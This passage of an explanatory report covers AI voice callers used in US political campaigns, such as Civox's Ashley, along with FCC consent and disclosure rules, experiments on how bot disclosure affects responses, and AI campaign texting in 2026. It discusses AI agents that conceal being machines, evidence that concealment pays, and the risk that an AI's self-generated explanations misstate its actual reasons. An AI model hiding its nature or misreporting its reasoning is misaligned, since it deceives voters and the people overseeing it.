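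The campaign was calling likely Democratic primary voters, and the software used a profile of each one. That sounds more like a list drawn from voter data than one of people who had signed up with Daniels. But she had run in the same district in 2022 and may have kept supporters' numbers from that race. The campaign could also have removed mobile numbers from the list before calling. The evidence is therefore a reason to ask about consent, but it does not show that consent was missing.

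The number of calls is uncertain too. iNFOnews reported that Ashley had completed more than 1,000 calls when Daniels announced the project on 12 December, while Civox spoke of thousands. Both figures could be right if Civox was counting unanswered calls. In that case Civox's figure is more relevant legally, because the FCC counts them too.

Even if every number was a landline, some questions would remain. Ashley named Daniels's campaign in its first sentence, which probably satisfied the duty to identify the caller. The reports do not mention opt-out instructions or a callback number, but they do not print the full script. They also do not mention how often the program called the same household.

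No complaint, lawsuit or enforcement action against Civox or the Daniels campaign over the calls appears to have been reported. This does not prove that the calls were lawful. A voter can complain to the FCC informally, and the press could easily miss such a complaint.

### Civox's later clients

Matt Diemer, who ran for Congress in Ohio and was also a Civox client, said that his AI would call only people who had opted in. If they had opted in by giving his campaign their numbers, he had the consent he needed to call both mobiles and landlines. But a campaign limited to such people cannot use the tool to reach voters who have never heard of the candidate, and those are the voters an underdog most needs to reach. Calling only people who have opted in also fits poorly with Civox's ambitions. In December 2023 Mouzykantskii told Tong and Coster that the company intended to make tens of thousands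 of calls a day by the end of that year. Few congressional candidates have enough supporters' phone numbers to keep that up for long.

Peter Dixon, a Democrat and cybersecurity entrepreneur running for Congress in Silicon Valley, used a Civox caller named Jennifer. It made thousands of calls on the weekend of 2 and 3 March 2024, just before California's primary and a little over three weeks after the FCC released its ruling on AI voices. Daniels might argue that her calls went out before the ruling, but Dixon could not have made that argument.

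Introducing itself as an AI did not exempt Jennifer from the consent rules. The FCC did not limit its ruling to cloned voices, and it wrote that the TCPA's demands "fully apply" even to AI calls that deceive nobody. The AFP report in Dawn was therefore wrong to say that the ruling did not affect Civox's callers because they do not pretend to be someone they are not. It was also wrong to say that the FCC had banned "cloned" voices. Under the FCC's ruling, the TCPA still allows them if the person called has consented.

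AFP's mistake is understandable, because the fake Biden calls dominated the news about the ruling and the FCC's chairwoman presented it as a tool against "voice cloning scams". But a campaign that relied on AFP's version could have called thousands of mobile phones without consent, believing that honest calls didn't need it. AFP did not report what kinds of phones Jennifer called or whether the voters had agreed to the calls, so it is unknown whether Dixon's campaign called mobile phones without consent. If the voters had consented, or if the calls went to home landlines and met the conditions, the campaign complied with the consent rules.

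Civox seems to have stopped operating. *Civox Ashley*, an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of civic technology projects, states that the project "has been put to rest". A second entry, last modified in March 2026, lists it as inactive. The directory gives no date or reason for the closure.

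## Telling voters that the caller is an AI

Telling voters that Ashley was an AI did not exempt the campaign from the consent rules. Daniels and Civox presented the disclosure as a matter of ethics, and both said they wanted to use AI transparently.

A campaign can tell a voter that the speaker is an AI, who is responsible for the call, and that the campaign is recording it. It can disclose any one of these without the others. For example, a hoaxer could admit to using a synthetic voice but hide who paid for the call, and a human volunteer could name the candidate but secretly record the voter.

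In its opening line, Ashley told voters that it was an AI calling for the campaign, and a notice told them that the call was being recorded. Politico reported that Civox designed the slightly metallic voice to remind people that they were talking to an AI. Voters heard this voice throughout the call, so it could alert those who had missed the opening line.

### What the law required in December 2023

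No federal rule required Ashley to introduce itself as an AI. Tong and Coster reported that Civox chose the robotic voice and the disclosure even though the law required neither. The FCC confirmed in August 2024 that its rules "do not require pre-call disclosures about the technology used". However, Ashley already had to name the campaign if its voice was artificial.

The recording notice mattered because Pennsylvania's wiretap law generally requires everyone on a call to consent before anyone records it. A voter who hears that the campaign is recording and keeps talking has probably consented. But the opening line that Politico quoted does not mention recording. If the software saved a voter's first words before giving the notice, it may have recorded them without consent. Press reports do not show whether recording began before the notice.

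### The case for disclosure

Daniels argued that AI callers would spread whether or not she used one, so it was better for voters to hear from an honest one first. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she hoped voters would get used to the technology "so that way they are not taken advantage of". She saw the alternative as waiting for Scott Perry to develop ethical rules for AI. Reis likewise told Politico that AI calling was "going to happen regardless". Expecting AI calls to spread anyway is a fair reason to try to set a good example early, though it would be a poor reason to build something harmful.

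David Fish's approval of Ashley's openness supports telling voters that the caller is an AI. He also thought people might ask a machine things they would not ask a person, which they can do only if they know it is a machine. But Fish was one voter, and he had recognized the machine at once, so his approval is weak evidence of how people would react to an AI they could not have recognized themselves.

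Civox also had a more self-interested reason to disclose. According to Jackson and Martin, it used the robotic voice and the introduction to avoid allegations of misrepresentation.

### What disclosure does not fix

A voter who knows that the caller is an AI still can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Wasim Khaled told the Inquirer that such a program gives the most probable answer, one "likely to be approximately correct". His comparison with a search engine's autofill understates what later models can do, but Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal and policy institute, raised the worry about accuracy again in October 2026. She warned that an AI could make false promises about a candidate or mislead voters with incomplete information (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, Associated Press).

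To prevent mistakes, Civox mainly limited Ashley to a narrow set of facts. For the mistakes that remained, Mouzykantskii pointed to the record of why Ashley made each decision. Developers could use such a record to fix a fault before the next thousand calls, while a campaign can't do as much about a volunteer who misremembers a policy. But the record would not help a voter who had already heard a wrong answer unless someone read the transcript and called back. Civox did not explain how it produced the record. If the program generated these explanations itself, they may not have been the real causes of what it said.

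Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen told Politico that hasty use of AI could "pollute the knowledge commons" until people stopped believing anything. An AI caller that says it is an AI does not prevent this, because a voter who has taken several calls from machines may start to doubt human callers too. A volunteer cannot easily prove over the phone that she is a person.

Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, feared that some people would not vote if campaigns used many AI callers, especially if the callers worked badly. Nobody has measured that effect for Ashley. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey offers some indirect support, since people thought worse of an organization when they learned that it would use an AI to contact them, but people who think less of a campaign may still vote.

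Voters who are told that the caller is an AI also learn very little about how their data will be used. Those who heard the notice agreed to be recorded when Civox had not decided whether to train its software on the calls. Jackson and Martin noted that records like these let campaigns target messages more precisely, and give small local campaigns a kind of data that only national ones used to have. They argued that a federal privacy law covering campaigns would do a lot to regulate this.

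Civox's broadest promise was the committee with the power to make Mouzykantskii disclose anything of concern about the company. That could have been a real check, because a small private startup otherwise publishes only what it likes. Tong and Coster described this power but did not mention any power to stop calls or delete recordings. Mouzykantskii was still setting up the committee in December 2023, and no report of its members or findings appears to exist. Civox seems to have closed since then, so it is unclear who now holds the recordings.

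### The incentive to stay silent

Mouzykantskii himself named the biggest weakness of voluntary disclosure when he told Tong and Coster that other companies would probably build callers that sounded nearly human and not reveal that they were AI. A few months later he told Jackson and Martin that with near-term improvements such programs "will sound exactly the same" as people. By then Sifry had heard a rival's caller that sounded far more human than Ashley.

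A field experiment had shown years earlier that a company might gain by not telling customers that a caller is a bot. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive tightly scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Of the customers the chatbot called, some were told at the beginning that the caller was a bot, some were told later, and some were never told.

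The undisclosed bot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a bot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent. For every 100 sales the undisclosed bot made, the disclosed one would have made about 20, roughly as many as an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew were curt, ended calls sooner, and judged the same bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop in purchases was smaller when the disclosure came late or the customer had used AI before.

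*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a newer study, found a milder effect. It tested a voice bot that called 11,000 drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot lowered the chance of a response by about 11 percent. Adding interjections and filler words to the bot's speech raised the response rate by over 5.6 percent and the length of conversations by 24.9 percent, and results still improved when the bot also disclosed what it was.

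The 80 percent and 11 percent drops after disclosure are not directly comparable, because one experiment counted purchases and the other counted responses. Drivers looking for work also have a reason to deal with a dispatcher, whether human or AI. Neither experiment involved voters. A campaign that hides an AI also risks a scandal if someone finds out, which may matter more to a candidate than to a lender. Still, disclosure lowered the results in both experiments, and a campaign manager who read them would see an advantage in saying nothing.

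The manager would also see an advantage in a warmer voice. Civox deliberately made Ashley sound metallic, but the freight experiment suggests that a company can disclose the AI in one sentence and then use a voice that sounds as human as possible to regain the lost attention. Drivers also told the more human-sounding bot more about themselves. In a campaign, the same design could lead voters to forget the disclosure and share more data.

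Not everyone in politics thinks voters need much protection here. Vincent Harris, a Republican consultant who worked on a chatbot version of Miami's mayor, Francis Suarez, told Jackson and Martin that "voters are not fools" and know the difference between the AI and the man. That is plausible for an on-screen chatbot that carries a politician's name, but much less so for an unexpected phone call in an ordinary voice.

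Most of the people interviewed for *Political Machines* (2024), a University of Texas report by Martin, Jackson and colleagues, doubted that voluntary limits on deception with AI would last after the first convincing demonstration that deception works. Jackson and Martin wrote that most guardrails against such deception were "normative and self-imposed". Even Republicans who were generally wary of regulation often wanted some rules. The interviews took place between January and April 2024. Hendrix (2024), in *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?*, lists 21 interviewees, including eight Democratic and four Republican consultants, three vendors and one candidate.

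Campaigns behaved better in 2024 than the interviewees had feared. In *Promise and Peril*, Jackson and Harper (2025) drew on 20 further interviews from the end of that year and found that most misuse of generative AI had not come from campaigns. They did not assume that this restraint would last into 2026. It may have come as much from inexperience as from principle, since campaigns had had little time to learn the tools.

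### From choice to legal duty

If a campaign loses listeners by saying that its caller is an AI, a rule that requires everyone to say so removes the disadvantage. The FCC proposed such a rule in August 2024, six months after its ruling on artificial voices. The rule would have defined an "AI-generated call" broadly, as an outbound call that uses machine learning or other computational technology to produce an artificial or prerecorded voice, or a text.

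Under the proposal's two main requirements, a caller asking for consent would have to make clear that the consent might cover AI-generated calls, and a caller using an AI-generated voice would have to say so at the beginning of each call. The second requirement would rule out the late disclosure that worked better in Luo's experiment. Ashley's first sentence would probably have satisfied it, and the metallic voice would have remained optional.

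The FCC also asked whether a special tone or icon should mark AI calls, and whether people should be able to refuse AI voices while still accepting other robocalls from the same organization. It proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI voices to communicate. It asked whether the disclosure would "add value" for people who already learn who is calling. The experiments suggest it would, because so many customers changed their behavior when they heard the disclosure.

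The comment period closed in October 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the rule by late 2026. The agency has since turned to other kinds of disclosure. In its *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), it proposed that phone companies show a verified caller name on the screen when the number is unlikely to be fake. This would help with hoaxes like the fake Biden calls, but a phone could correctly display a campaign's name without showing that the voice was synthetic. Hutnik and Wainwright (2025) pointed out in *Look Who's Calling* that the FCC also considered, in the same notice, changing the requirement that prerecorded calls include a phone number. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for comments on making some companies disclose when a foreign call center is handling a call. If that became a rule and the AI proposal did not, federal rules would require those companies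 to disclose that a human agent was abroad, but not that an agent was a machine.

In December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced that the agency would consider setting a national standard for what AI models must report and disclose, which would override conflicting state rules (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Such a standard could cover only what developers publish about their systems, without requiring that voters be told when a caller is an AI. Depending on what counted as a conflict, it might even override state laws that protect voters more directly.

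WNYC reported in July 2026 that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in their first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule for AI that gives voters election information. The report does not list Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania had no law on election deepfakes when Ashley began calling, though such a law would probably not have covered a voice that imitated nobody.

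Disclosure would matter more if the consent rules were looser. On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on mobile phones without prior consent. It argued that the current rules "chill important political speech" and that AI could help it reach voters in more languages, much as Daniels had argued. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group offered as at most three calls to a line in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, a do-not-call list, and no charge to the person called, with no requirement to tell voters that the voice is an AI.

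Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, told Swenson that the change would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that voters might not know how an AI agent was capturing or reusing their data. The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, and no decision appears to have followed.

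### AI answers to voters' texts in 2026

By 2026 the argument over disclosure had largely shifted from calls to text messages, which have no metallic voice to remind voters that they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure in texts is also hard to time, because the AI usually takes over only when the voter replies to a human's text. A notice in the first text comes before the AI has written anything, and a voter who skims it may assume that the same person is still writing. The FCC's 2024 proposal would have done little about this, because for texts it covered only autodialed messages and required disclosure only when the campaign obtained consent.

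Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, a company that helps campaigns text voters, told WNYC that he did not think it was ethical to use generative AI to communicate with them. He said a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but also "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing". Justice sells a competing service, so he has a commercial reason to object. Even so, if a text conversation works only while the voter believes that a person is writing, the campaign is relying on a false belief. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which does organizing and fundraising for progressives, was more concerned about what the bots might say. He warned that people can lead them into saying "some pretty horrific things", possibly in the candidate's voice.

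The companies selling these tools respond that voters benefit too. Tom Carroll, who co-founded Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that his product was "just as much a tool for the voter", who can text the number with a question at any time in the campaign. Voters would still have that benefit if the campaign disclosed the AI. Convos encourages its clients to disclose it in the opening text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, but each campaign decides whether to do so, and it may get fewer replies if it does.

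Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told WNYC that his company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred messages. He said some people talked to the agent for hours. He also said his clients were reluctant to discuss their use of it publicly, partly to protect their methods and because they did not know how voters would react. Daniels, by contrast, had publicized her AI caller.

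Some candidates talk publicly about using AI. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), but his campaign used chatbots to text voters. He called using them probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and justified it as another way to make people feel "seen and listened to".

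Stefanie Party, a 44-year-old in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told WNYC that even if she were talking to an AI that claimed to give her good information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that". Besides a label saying "AI", she would need to know which campaign had sent the message and have some reason to believe it.
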